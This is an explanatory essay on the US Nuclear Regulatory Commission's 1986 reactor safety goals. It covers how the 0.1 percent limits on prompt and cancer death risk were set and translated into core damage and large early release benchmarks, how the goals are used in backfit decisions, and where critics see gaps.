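# The NRC's 1986 safety goals and the 0.1 percent rule for acceptable reactor risk

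## What did the NRC decide in 1986, and why?

In August 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors, published a policy statement on how much risk a nuclear power plant may add for people living nearby. It set two limits. For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident "should not exceed one-tenth of one percent" of the risk that Americans generally face from all other fatal accidents, such as car crashes and falls. A prompt death, or prompt fatality, is one caused by acute radiation exposure soon after an accident, whereas a cancer caused by radiation may take many years to kill. For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed the same fraction of the cancer risk from all other causes.

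The commissioners intended these limits, the quantitative health objectives (QHOs), to measure whether two broader safety goals, which they stated in words, were met. Reaching agreement took seven years, and the final policy left out several numbers that the drafters had proposed.

### Core damage, containment and risk assessment

A reactor's core holds the nuclear fuel in metal tubes, and in most US plants water carries the heat away. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats, the tubes rupture and the core may melt. A gas-tight shell called the containment surrounds the reactor and is meant to keep radioactive material out of the open air. A core melt may harm nobody outside if the containment stays intact, but it can kill people if the containment fails too.

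Engineers rely on defense in depth, which means placing several different safeguards between the fuel and the public so that no single failure can cause a disaster. Conservative design and backup cooling reduce the chance of core damage. Containment, sites away from cities, and emergency planning limit the harm if the core melts.

Accident frequencies are stated per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one accident a century on average.

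Analysts estimate a frequency that low with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), illustrates the method with a parachute jump. An event tree starts from the jump and branches at each safeguard: the main chute opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve opens or fails. A fault tree works back from a failure to its causes. The reserve fails if it tangles or never deploys. It never deploys only if the rip cord breaks and the automatic release also fails, perhaps because of a dead battery. Suppose the main chute fails on 1 jump in 1,000, and the reserve fails on 1 in 100 of those jumps. Then 1 jump in 100,000 ends in death. For a reactor, analysts repeat this for many valves, pumps and power supplies, add up the sequences that end in a melted core, and estimate how much radioactivity would escape and how many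 people it would kill. Multiplying the failure rates is misleading if one cause can disable more than one safeguard at once, as an electrical fire can in a reactor.

### Why there was no number before 1975

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to work out what that meant. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, the AEC judged plants safe without directly asking "how safe is safe enough?" or measuring the risk that remained. Its engineers worked from design basis accidents, a list of mishaps that every plant had to withstand under pessimistic assumptions. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982), written for the research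 organization RAND, pointed out that compiling the list took intuition. It added that under an older version of the method, an accident that experts dismissed as incredible could still carry more risk than one they considered credible, because its consequences were so much larger.

The AEC had tried to estimate the risk of a severe accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that one with failed containment could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts polled by the AEC put the likelihood at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, but the agency conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the true figure. It commissioned new estimates for an update in the mid-1960s but published neither of the two results. A contractor working from sparse operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation.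 A rival method implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident.

Until 1966, regulators could argue that the containment would hold whatever happened to the core. That year, Wellock recounts, experts reviewing new and larger designs realized that a molten core might have enough energy to break through it. From then on, the case for safety depended on a severe accident being improbable, and nobody could show how improbable it was. For example, the manufacturer General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor's emergency shutdown system failing were about 1 in 400 trillion, while AEC staff used 1 in 1,000.

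The British engineer F. R. Farmer drew a curve of tolerable accident frequencies in 1967, and AEC staff suggested in 1973 that serious accidents should be rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year. But there was no way to check whether a real plant met such limits.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) supplied the method. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it in 1972, and many in the agency hoped it would reassure the public. Rasmussen's team of nearly 60 experts was the first to combine fault trees and event trees in a single analysis. In 1973, Rasmussen told the commissioners to expect a core melt with serious health effects about once in a million years. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and failures with a common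 cause, while comparatively little came from the catastrophic ruptures that had preoccupied designers.

The team also concluded that few core melts would kill many people. Solomon and Nelson cite its estimate of 0.003 early deaths a year for 100 reactors, or about one every 330 years. The estimates were very uncertain. In a reanalysis they also cite, the core-melt frequency at the 95 percent confidence level is ten times the figure at the 50 percent level. Critics attacked the final report of October 1975 for gaps in its data, faulty calculations and a summary that compared these uncertain results with well-measured risks such as air crashes. In early 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support for the report.

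### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but the valve then stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so cooling water poured out unnoticed. The operators, misled about the water level, cut back the emergency water supply and uncovered the core. About half of the core melted, according to an earlier version of the backgrounder, but the containment was not breached. The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and investigators detected no health effects.

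This was close to the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had highlighted, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, and it restored much of the study's credibility. It also discredited the 1967 claim by the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. It recommended that the regulator be required to "establish and explain safety-cost trade-offs," with a presumption in favor of a safety improvement unless its costs clearly outweighed it. The NRC replied that it was ready to write an explicit policy on its safety philosophy. William Travers, later the agency's senior staff official, told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the policy came directly from the Kemeny recommendations. The idea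 of numerical limits predated the accident, but the NRC committed to adopting a policy only afterward.

### From the first proposal to the trial version

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that reviews reactor safety for the Commission, had asked for quantitative goals seven weeks after the accident. In October 1980 it sent the commissioners a trial scheme with two numbers for each kind of risk, an upper limit beyond which it would not accept a plant and a lower goal to aim for. The numbers covered damage inside the reactor, risk to the most exposed individual and risk to society as a whole. The goal for a large-scale fuel melt was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made a much lower figure hard to demonstrate, so the committee added a separate limit on large releases once fuel had melted.

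For risk to society, the committee used coal as its benchmark. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a large reactor produces in a year. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it set an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2. The limits for early deaths were five times stricter. The committee also used a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Applied as an exponent, the coefficient makes an accident with 1,000 early deaths count as much as about 4,000 accidents with one early death each.

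In addition to these limits, the committee wanted risks to be "as low as reasonably achievable." Under this principle, which comes from radiation protection, a plant keeps making improvements until they cost too much for their benefit. The committee tentatively set the maximum cost at $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted, after the weighting for large accidents.

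Industry also proposed limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum suggested capping an individual's risk of death at 1 in 100,000 a year, while Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 criteria from the United States and abroad and found that they often differed by orders of magnitude, even though the reasons given for them were equally plausible. They proposed a composite of their own and called the basis for its numbers "simple and highly subjective." Their survey is good evidence that the NRC could not have made its choice by technical analysis alone.

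After two public workshops in 1981, the Commission issued a draft in February 1982. The draft kept separate individual and societal goals but replaced the committee's paired numbers with a ratio, 0.1 percent of the risks people already bear. It gave no extra weight to accidents with many deaths. In 1983 the Commission issued a revised version for a two-year trial, during which the NRC would not use the goals in licensing or require anyone to perform a PRA.

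| Provision | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on prompt deaths | 0.1 percent, for an individual or the population within 1 mile | 0.1 percent, for the average individual within 1 mile | Same as 1983 |
| Limit on cancer deaths | 0.1 percent, within 50 miles | 0.1 percent, within 50 miles | 0.1 percent, within 10 miles |
| "As low as reasonably achievable" | In the societal goal | Absent | Absent |
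| $1,000 per person-rem averted | For improvements beyond the limits | Mainly for plants that miss a limit | Absent |
| Core melt below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Included | Included, but subordinate to the health limits | Absent |

A person-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose. If 1,000 people each receive 1 rem, their collective dose is 1,000 person-rem. At $1,000 per person-rem, a modification that prevented that dose would be worth up to $1 million.

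During the trial, NRC staff compared several past decisions with those the goals would have supported. According to the NRC history, the two generally agreed, though the staff cautioned that the result depended on how one applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the numerical limits. The trial had more effect on the cancer limit. A steering group of senior staff favored averaging the risk over 10 miles instead of 50, and the ACRS agreed. Averaging over 50 miles mixes the most exposed residents with many who would receive little radiation, so the smaller zone makes the limit harder to meet. The ACRS also observed that the cancer limit does not really measure risk to society, because it does not account for how many people an accident affects. For example, a plant with 1,000 neighbors can have the same percentage as one with 100,000.

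By 1986 the Commission had dropped both the $1,000 cost figure and the numerical core-melt objective. Dropping the cost figure suited the ACRS, which had worried that cost-benefit analysis would come to dominate safety decisions. The ACRS had also pressed for more emphasis on core melt, but the Commission gave it less, replacing the number with a statement that it sought "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would occur at a US plant. The commissioners explained that such an accident could erode public confidence and destabilize the industry regardless of its effect on health. Three Mile Island had done both while harming almost nobody, so limits on deaths alone could not account for this kind of damage.

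Early in 1986, NRC staff recommended against stating the 0.1 percent limits as separate expectations in the policy. The ACRS objected, and the commissioners kept the limits.

### The final text

The individual safety goal is that the public should have enough protection from the consequences of plant operation that "individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health." The societal goal is that the risks to life and health from nuclear plants should be similar to or lower than those of producing electricity with "viable competing technologies," and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

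The two QHOs turn these aims into ratios:

- **Prompt deaths.** For an average individual in the vicinity of a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1 percent of the total prompt-death risk from the other accidents to which the US population is generally exposed.
- **Cancer deaths.** For the population in the area near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 percent of the total fatal cancer risk from all other causes.

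"Vicinity" means within 1 mile of the site boundary, where the calculated risk of prompt death is greatest. If nobody lives that close, analysts assume one person lives 1 mile from the boundary. To find the risk to the "average individual," they average the estimated risks of everyone living in the zone, so a household at the boundary may face a risk above the limit while the plant still complies. The ACRS had proposed in 1980 to protect the most exposed person. For cancer, "near" means within 10 miles, where the Commission expected most of the significant exposure. The cancer limit covers routine emissions as well as accidents, although the Commission thought routine emissions were too small to need regular analysis. The Commission also proposed, for its staff to study, a guideline that the chance of a large release be less than 1 in a million per reactor-year.

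The commissioners chose 0.1 percent by judgment, not calculation. They considered the ratio low enough that people living or working near a plant "would have no special concern due to the plant's proximity." They added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant, and they did not specify where significant risk begins.

The Commission used the word "acceptable" to describe risks, not deaths. It wrote that it would never regard a death from a nuclear plant as a routine or permitted event. It compared reactors with driving, swimming, flying and burning coal for electricity, all of which society accepts knowing that some people will die as a result. Taking a risk can be reasonable even if nobody would accept a death that results from it.

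The Commission left the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of facilities that make and handle fuel, out of the goals because it had examined those risks separately and found them quite small. It also left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks, but it promised to do whatever was needed to keep them very low. The 0.1 percent limits therefore cover equipment failures, human error and natural events such as earthquakes, as far as analysts can estimate them.

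## How does the 0.1 percent rule become numbers for a reactor?

NRC staff read the two QHOs as limits of 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death and 2 in a million per year for fatal cancer. For a particular plant, they usually check two accident frequencies against benchmarks low enough to keep the health risks within these limits, rather than calculating the risks themselves. Neither benchmark appears in the 1986 statement. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the estimated number of large radioactive releases per reactor-year that happen before people nearby can evacuate.

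### From death rates to limits

NRC staff set out the arithmetic in an appendix to *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure for Future Plant Licensing* (2007). About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, and 0.1 percent of that is 5 in 10 million. About 1 in 500 die of cancer each year, and 0.1 percent of that is 2 in a million.

If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, the first limit is one expected prompt death every 2,000 years. If 100,000 people live within ten miles, the cancer limit is one expected death every five years, while other cancers kill about 200 of them every year. Nobody could find an increase that small in health records, because chance alone moves the yearly total by a dozen or more, so compliance has to be calculated.

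The death rates behind these limits are old. The accident rate reflects the mid-1970s, when motor vehicles caused about half of accidental deaths, according to *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a paper from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which advocates for advanced reactors. The NRC rounded the cancer rate up from 1.8 to 2 in 1,000.

Recent figures give similar limits. The National Center for Health Statistics provisionally counted 184,265 accidental deaths and 622,832 cancer deaths in 2025, as Tsai (2026) reports in *Provisional Data*. In a population of roughly 342 million, those are rates of 5.4 in 10,000 and 1.8 in 1,000. The 0.1 percent rule would then set limits of 5.4 in 10 million for prompt death, slightly looser than the limit in use, and 1.8 in a million for cancer death, slightly stricter.

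The accident death rate changed considerably in between, however. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, it rose from 5 in 10,000 in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, mostly because of drug overdoses. Because the limit is defined relative to other risks, applying the ratio to each year's deaths would have loosened the prompt-death limit by 36 percent in those six years and then tightened it by about a fifth by 2025, without any change at a reactor.

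The limit also depends on which deaths analysts count. The group doubts that overdoses are accidents to which Americans are "generally exposed," as the QHO requires, and leaving them out would keep the accident limit near 5 in 10 million. For cancer, analysts can use either the raw death rate or one adjusted for the aging of the population. The adjusted rate fell from 2 in 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 1,000 in 2022, which would cut the cancer limit by 30 percent.

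The NRC has avoided these problems by keeping the original round numbers, so a rule that the commissioners wrote as a ratio now works as two fixed limits. The same limits appear in industry guidance for advanced reactors that the agency endorsed in 2020, according to the NRC history.

### Why regulators use surrogates

Calculating the health risk itself takes a full PRA, called a Level 3 PRA, which covers core damage, the release of radioactive material, and the resulting harm to people nearby. That harm depends on the weather and on how quickly residents evacuate. For cancer, it also depends on whether the authorities later restrict local food or move people off contaminated land.

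Each stage takes more work than the one before and gives a less certain answer. Many decisions also concern a small change at one plant, and NRC staff considered it impractical to repeat the whole calculation every time. They instead use surrogates, which are easier to estimate and stand in for the health risk. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, gave another reason for preferring large early release frequency (LERF): it reflects activities under the plant owner's control. For example, an owner can improve a backup pump but can't control the wind direction, which affects the health risk.

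Surrogates are possible for existing US reactors because researchers have studied severe accidents in these water-cooled designs extensively. A reactor with a different coolant or a much smaller core might release far less radioactivity, or release it more slowly, so the same frequencies would imply a different risk to people nearby.

### The calculation for CDF and LERF

For every accident that could kill people nearby, analysts multiply its frequency by the chance that it kills a given neighbor, and then add up the results:

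*Individual risk = sum over all accidents of (frequency per reactor-year × chance of death given that accident)*

The chance of death is the average for everyone living in the zone.

To get from this sum to a single benchmark, NRC staff assumed that one worst-case accident accounts for all of the risk. For prompt deaths, they chose an accident in which a large hole opens in the containment before people have evacuated, and nothing filters the radioactive material on its way out. They took the chance of death from *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), an NRC study of five US plants better known as NUREG-1150. At one of those plants, Surry in Virginia, such a release would kill the average person within a mile with a probability of 0.03. For a LERF of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the risk is:

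*1 in 100,000 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million per year*

The limit of 5 in 10 million is about 1.7 times higher.

For cancer, the staff assumed that the containment is open in every core damage accident, so that each one causes a large release, but that people have evacuated in time to avoid prompt deaths. The highest chance of a fatal cancer for the average person within ten miles of Surry was 0.004. The estimates were very uncertain, so the staff deliberately picked one from the high end. For a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year:

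*1 in 10,000 × 0.004 = 4 in 10 million per year*

The limit of 2 in a million is five times higher.

| | Prompt death, within 1 mile | Fatal cancer, within 10 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US risk per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| QHO, at 0.1 percent | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Surrogate, per reactor-year | LERF of 1 in 100,000 | CDF of 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of death given the accident | 0.03 | 0.004 |
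| Resulting risk per year | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Highest frequency that meets the QHO | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A plant could meet the CDF benchmark and still exceed the prompt-death limit. If the containment failed early in every core damage accident, a CDF of 1 in 10,000 would give a risk of 3 in a million, six times the limit. To meet the limit at that CDF, the containment has to prevent a large early release in at least five out of six core damage accidents.

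The Nuclear Innovation Alliance considers these derivations extremely conservative. The release used for the 0.03 figure contributes only 8 percent of Surry's total prompt-death risk, and the one used for the 0.004 figure contributes 0.2 percent of its cancer risk. Most of the risk comes from releases that are more frequent but less deadly. The group also objects that no single accident dominates the risk, although the staff had assumed one did. This objection matters less, because applying the worst case to every accident can only overstate the total. One release in the Surry results has a slightly higher chance of prompt death, 0.034, but using it would still leave the risk under the limit.

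Both probabilities come from one plant, which is a more serious weakness. Surry's reactor produces 2,441 megawatts of heat. Many US reactors are larger and hold more radioactive material, and weather and evacuation times differ from site to site. The factor of 1.7 for prompt deaths is a small margin for a site where a release would be much deadlier.

The two benchmarks also have different origins. NRC staff derived the LERF figure from the prompt-death limit, whereas the ACRS had proposed the figure of 1 in 10,000 for core melt in 1980, ten years before NUREG-1150. The 2007 calculation shows that this CDF is low enough to meet the cancer limit, but a CDF five times higher would also have met it, so the calculation does not explain why the NRC chose 1 in 10,000. Travers therefore warned the commissioners that making the CDF benchmark a fundamental goal could set a stricter standard than the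 QHOs for most plants.

### How the benchmarks changed after 1986

The only accident frequency in the 1986 statement was a large-release guideline of 1 in a million per reactor-year, which the commissioners had merely asked their staff to study. The statement is often wrongly credited with the CDF limit. The guideline applied to the large release frequency (LRF), which counts large releases at any time in an accident, including after an evacuation. The ACRS had recommended a similar figure that April. Commissioner James Asselstine agreed to the statement, but in separate views he also called for a containment performance standard.

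In 1987 the ACRS proposed arranging the goals in levels, according to the NRC history. The two safety goals would be at the top, followed by the QHOs, the large-release guideline and finally objectives for the plant itself. These included a core-melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 for all but a few existing plants, and less than a 1 in 10 chance that a core melt would lead to a large release. The committee also wanted an objective for how well a plant is run, because the available methods mostly analyzed its design. It never worked out how to express that as a number in the plan.

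The commissioners supported the approach and in June 1990 gave detailed instructions. They called a CDF of less than 1 in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations on accident prevention. For new designs that evolved from existing reactors, they accepted a 0.1 probability that the containment fails if the core is damaged (the conditional containment failure probability). They did not want either number to become a requirement.

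They also worried that a containment target could discourage prevention. Suppose a design would have 100 core damage accidents over a very long period, and its containment would fail in 10 of them. It just meets the 0.1 target. If engineers then eliminate 50 of the accidents that the containment would have survived, the failure probability rises to 10 in 50, or 0.2. The design now misses the target even though it is no more likely to release radioactivity and half as likely to damage its core. The commissioners therefore let designers propose an engineering test instead of a probability. The test they approved in 1993 for a later group of designs was that the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents.

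Multiplying the two 1990 benchmarks gives a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for core damage with containment failure. That is ten times the large-release guideline, so a plant could meet both benchmarks and still exceed the guideline.

Meanwhile the staff were trying to define a large release. In 1989 they suggested defining it as any release that could cause one prompt death outside the plant. The commissioners wanted a definition based on the amount released, regardless of the site, so the staff looked for the amount that could kill at least one person at a typical site. In 1990 the commissioners believed that the large-release guideline was within a factor of ten of the QHOs. By May 1993 the staff had concluded that it was several orders of magnitude stricter than the QHOs, whatever definition they used.

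Suppose a release kills one of 1,000 people living within a mile. If the chance of such a release is 1 in a million per reactor-year, the average resident's annual risk of dying from it is 1 in a billion, or 1/500 of the prompt-death limit. The ACRS argued that a definition consistent with the QHOs would be redundant, while a stricter one would effectively replace the safety goals. In June 1993 the Commission let the staff abandon the work.

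The nuclear industry introduced LERF in 1995, in an Electric Power Research Institute guide to help utilities use PRA. The guide's definition covered containment failures large enough to let out the contents within an hour, if they happened before the melting core broke through the reactor vessel or within four hours afterward. It also covered core damage accidents in which radioactive material bypassed the containment. In 1997 NRC staff adopted a broader definition, which covered releases that came before an effective evacuation and could cause prompt health effects. They proposed judging changes to operating plants by LERF and CDF, with benchmarks of 1 in 100,000 for LERF and 1 in 10,000 for CDF.

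The NRC moved from LRF to LERF, a surrogate that tracks prompt deaths more closely but leaves out large releases that occur after people have left. Under a 2012 decision, new reactors still use the older measures, LRF and the containment failure probability, until about the time they first receive fuel, when they switch to LERF.

In 2000, Travers and the NRC staff recommended updating the policy statement by adding the CDF and LERF benchmarks and deleting the large-release guideline. The commissioners agreed. But when Travers submitted the revised text in January 2001, they declined to issue it and asked for a more thorough revision later, and the statement has not changed since 1986.

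### Mean estimates

A PRA produces a range of possible results rather than a single frequency, because analysts are unsure how often equipment fails, how operators will react and how a molten core behaves. In the 1986 statement, the commissioners chose to compare the mean of that range with the QHOs.

The mean gives weight to unlikely but very bad possibilities. Suppose analysts think that a plant's true CDF is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 or 2 in 10,000. The middle value is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 7 in 100,000 because the highest value is so much larger than the others. The plant meets the benchmark of 1 in 10,000, although there is a one in three chance that its true CDF is twice the benchmark. Using the mean is therefore more cautious than using the middle value, but a plant can still pass without analysts being confident that its true CDF is below the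 benchmark.

A mean also covers only what analysts have put into the model, so an accident that nobody has thought of adds nothing to it. NRC guidance, as Travers describes it, distinguishes uncertainty about the inputs, such as a pump's failure rate, from uncertainty about whether the model is right and whether it is complete. The commissioners acknowledged in 1986 that experience of severe accidents was lacking and told staff to support the numbers with engineering arguments and defense in depth.

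### How real plants compare

The Surry results in NUREG-1150 are far below both limits. The figures reproduced by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance add up to a prompt-death risk of about 1.6 in 100 million per year, about one-thirtieth of the limit. The fatal cancer risk is about 1.7 in a billion, less than a thousandth of its limit. The releases that contribute most to the prompt-death risk have a combined frequency of about 1.3 in a million per reactor-year, which is well within the LERF benchmark but slightly above the 1986 guideline for large releases.

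These results fit the commissioners' expectation that a plant meeting the prompt-death limit would usually be well below the cancer limit too. NRC staff had relied on the same expectation in 1989, when they saw no need for a separate cancer surrogate.

In their June 1990 instructions, the commissioners wrote that a sample of plants appeared to do better than the QHOs required, which might or might not mean that the regulations were too strict. They added that PRA was still too uncertain for the QHOs to serve as licensing requirements. According to the NRC history, newer designs have estimated risks no more than a tenth of those of operating reactors, and in the 1990s manufacturers and utilities were already aiming for a CDF of 1 in 100,000.

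But the comparison with Surry has gaps. The probabilities NRC staff took from NUREG-1150 cover only accidents that start inside the plant, which excludes earthquakes. NUREG-1150 was also the agency's last Level 3 study for more than 30 years. The NRC later began a new one to use better methods and cover risks the earlier work left out, including accidents while a reactor is shut down, accidents involving several reactors at one site, and radioactive material outside the reactor.

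NRC staff apply the limits per reactor-year, but people living near a shared site face the risk from every reactor on it. On the staff's worst-case assumption, two reactors that each just met the LERF benchmark would together expose nearby residents to a prompt-death risk of up to 6 in 10 million per year, which is above the limit for one reactor. A single earthquake or power failure could also damage both reactors at once, and adding separate estimates for each would not capture the larger release.

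## What has the target decided in practice, and where does it fall short?

No US reactor has to meet the safety goals to get or keep a license. The commissioners wrote in 1986 that the goals did not replace the NRC's regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. The goals have constrained the regulator more than plant owners. NRC staff use benchmarks linked to the goals when deciding whether a new safety requirement is worth imposing on existing plants, which makes it hard to add requirements for a plant that already meets the benchmarks.

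### Legal force

Every reactor must meet the standard of adequate protection. The NRC presumes that a plant meets it by complying with the regulations. According to the NRC history, the agency can still demand more if it discovers an unforeseen hazard or finds that a known one is much more likely than it had thought.

In 1989 the ACRS suggested an indirect link between the goals and the adequate protection standard. The NRC would judge its regulations by whether the plants licensed under them, as a class, met the goals. NRC staff saw the goals as something to aim for but not necessarily reach. In June 1990 the commissioners told staff to consider the goals routinely when writing regulations, but not to use them for decisions on particular licenses. Adequate protection remained a case-by-case finding, and the commissioners saw no need to define it in general or tie it to the goals.

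A plant can therefore exceed a QHO and still operate legally, while one far below both QHOs can be in violation, for example if its owner skips required tests on a pump that contributes little to the estimated risk.

### The screening test for new requirements

The main use of the goals is in decisions about backfits, which are new requirements for plants that already have a permit or license. If a backfit goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC may impose it only if it would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. The commissioners never attached a number to "substantial." Staff guidelines from 1995 fill the gap with a screening test for reactors:

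1. **Change in CDF.** Staff estimate how much the requirement would lower the plant's mean CDF. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is clearly substantial.
2. **Containment performance.** Staff also consider the chance that core damage leads to early containment failure, or to a release that bypasses the containment. They give a proposal more emphasis if that chance is above 0.1. In some cases a manager decides whether the analysis should go on.
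3. **Costs and benefits.** If the proposal passes, staff compare what it would cost with the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a plant has a CDF of 3 in 10,000 per year, mostly because it could lose electric power, and an extra generator would lower this to 1 in 10,000. The reduction of 2 in 10,000 passes the first step. Over 30 years, the generator would prevent 0.006 accidents on average. If each accident would cause a collective dose of 1 million person-rem, the generator would avert 6,000 person-rem, worth $6 million at the 1983 trial policy's rate of $1,000 per person-rem. Staff would add the property damage avoided and compare the total with the price of the generator.

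If the plant starts with a CDF of 1 in 10,000, exactly at the benchmark, no improvement could achieve a clearly substantial reduction without eliminating core damage altogether. Supporters of a new requirement would have to rely on containment performance, a manager's judgment or qualitative arguments, which the commissioners explicitly allowed in 1993. An NRC office director can also decide that the screening criteria do not apply.

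NRC staff have also used the QHOs themselves to argue against a requirement. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, they studied whether to make owners move used fuel from cooling pools to dry casks sooner. They concluded in 2013 that the risk from the pools was already far below the QHOs, so the change would add little safety. The commissioners closed the question the following year.

### The number of people at risk

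Commissioner Frederick Bernthal supported the 1986 statement but wrote separately that a plant in New York's Central Park could meet its limits. Both QHOs limit the average risk to each person, regardless of how many people live nearby. If 8 million people lived within ten miles of a plant that just met the cancer limit, it would be expected to cause 16 cancer deaths a year.

A good reason to limit individual risk is that it gives a farmer the same protection as a city resident, whereas a limit on total deaths alone would let a remote plant expose its few neighbors to much more danger. The NRC takes population into account elsewhere. Its siting regulations favor sparsely populated areas, and its cost-benefit analyses count the total radiation dose across the population, so a safety improvement is worth more near a city.

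But neither of these practices gives the societal safety goal a numerical limit, though the NRC had proposals for one. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum suggested a cap of 0.1 expected deaths a year, across the whole exposed population, for every 1,000 megawatts of electrical capacity. A 1,000-megawatt plant in the Central Park example would reach 160 times that cap. General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed a curve that allowed less frequent accidents to cause more deaths. In one version, an accident that caused 100 fatal cancers could happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

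### Why 0.1 percent?

The commissioners' reasoning does not rule out 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave a practical argument for having numerical goals, but it doesn't favor 0.1 percent over other figures. The committee told the commissioners in 1987 that regulators and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals and probabilistic risk assessment than without them.

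Surry's estimated risks are so far below the QHOs that the plant would still pass even if the limits were ten times stricter. The CDF benchmark of 1 in 10,000 affects more decisions than the exact percentage in the 0.1 percent rule, because it determines what counts as clearly substantial in the screening test. The benchmark deserves at least as much scrutiny, especially since the ACRS proposed it without deriving it from either health limit.

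### Evacuation and contaminated land

At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems and three reactor cores melted. Nobody died of acute radiation exposure, but more than 100,000 people left their homes, and some hospital patients and elderly residents died as a result of the evacuation. The QHOs would reflect very little of this, because evacuation lowers people's radiation dose, and therefore both of the risks that the QHOs measure, while the harm it causes is not counted. LERF has the same gap because it excludes releases after an evacuation. CDF does include such accidents, but it counts a core melt that contaminates a region the same as one that stays inside the containment.

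The NRC knew about this problem from the start. The ACRS discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers in 1980 but could not justify a specific limit. General Atomic proposed a property damage limit of about $300 million for an accident with a frequency near 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, based partly on what insurers would cover. In 1985 the NRC's steering group recommended leaving out the loss of land and water beyond their economic value, because it was too hard to quantify.

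The commissioners have since turned down two chances to change the policy:

- **2001.** NRC staff had acknowledged that a goal for land contamination would send a clear message about its importance. They advised against a numerical goal because their tools for estimating contamination far from a plant were weak, and instead proposed a general statement that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. This proposal fell with the rest of the revised policy, which the commissioners declined to issue because they wanted staff to focus on other work on using risk in regulation.
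- **2013.** After Fukushima, staff offered the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage, modeled on the safety goals. Most of the ACRS supported it, while three members preferred to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The commissioners chose the update. They wrote that economic consequences "should not be treated as equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection.

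The commissioners' position has some logic, since property can be replaced or compensated for and the cost-benefit stage already includes damage outside the plant. But a proposal normally reaches that stage only after passing a screening test that does not measure contamination. Losing a home and a community is also more than an economic loss. The argument that contamination is hard to measure was stronger in 1985 than it is after Fukushima, which produced a great deal of evidence about how a large evacuation affects people.

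### PRA and the accident record

In 1987 the ACRS attributed the goals' limits to "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk." The NRC (2026) agreed with a member of the public who said, quoting a National Academy of Engineering report, that new accident scenarios will always challenge expectations.

Worldwide, reactor cores have melted more often than the benchmark of once per 10,000 reactor-years. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 7,000. Both rates are also higher than the 1 in 17,000 that Rasmussen's team estimated in 1974.

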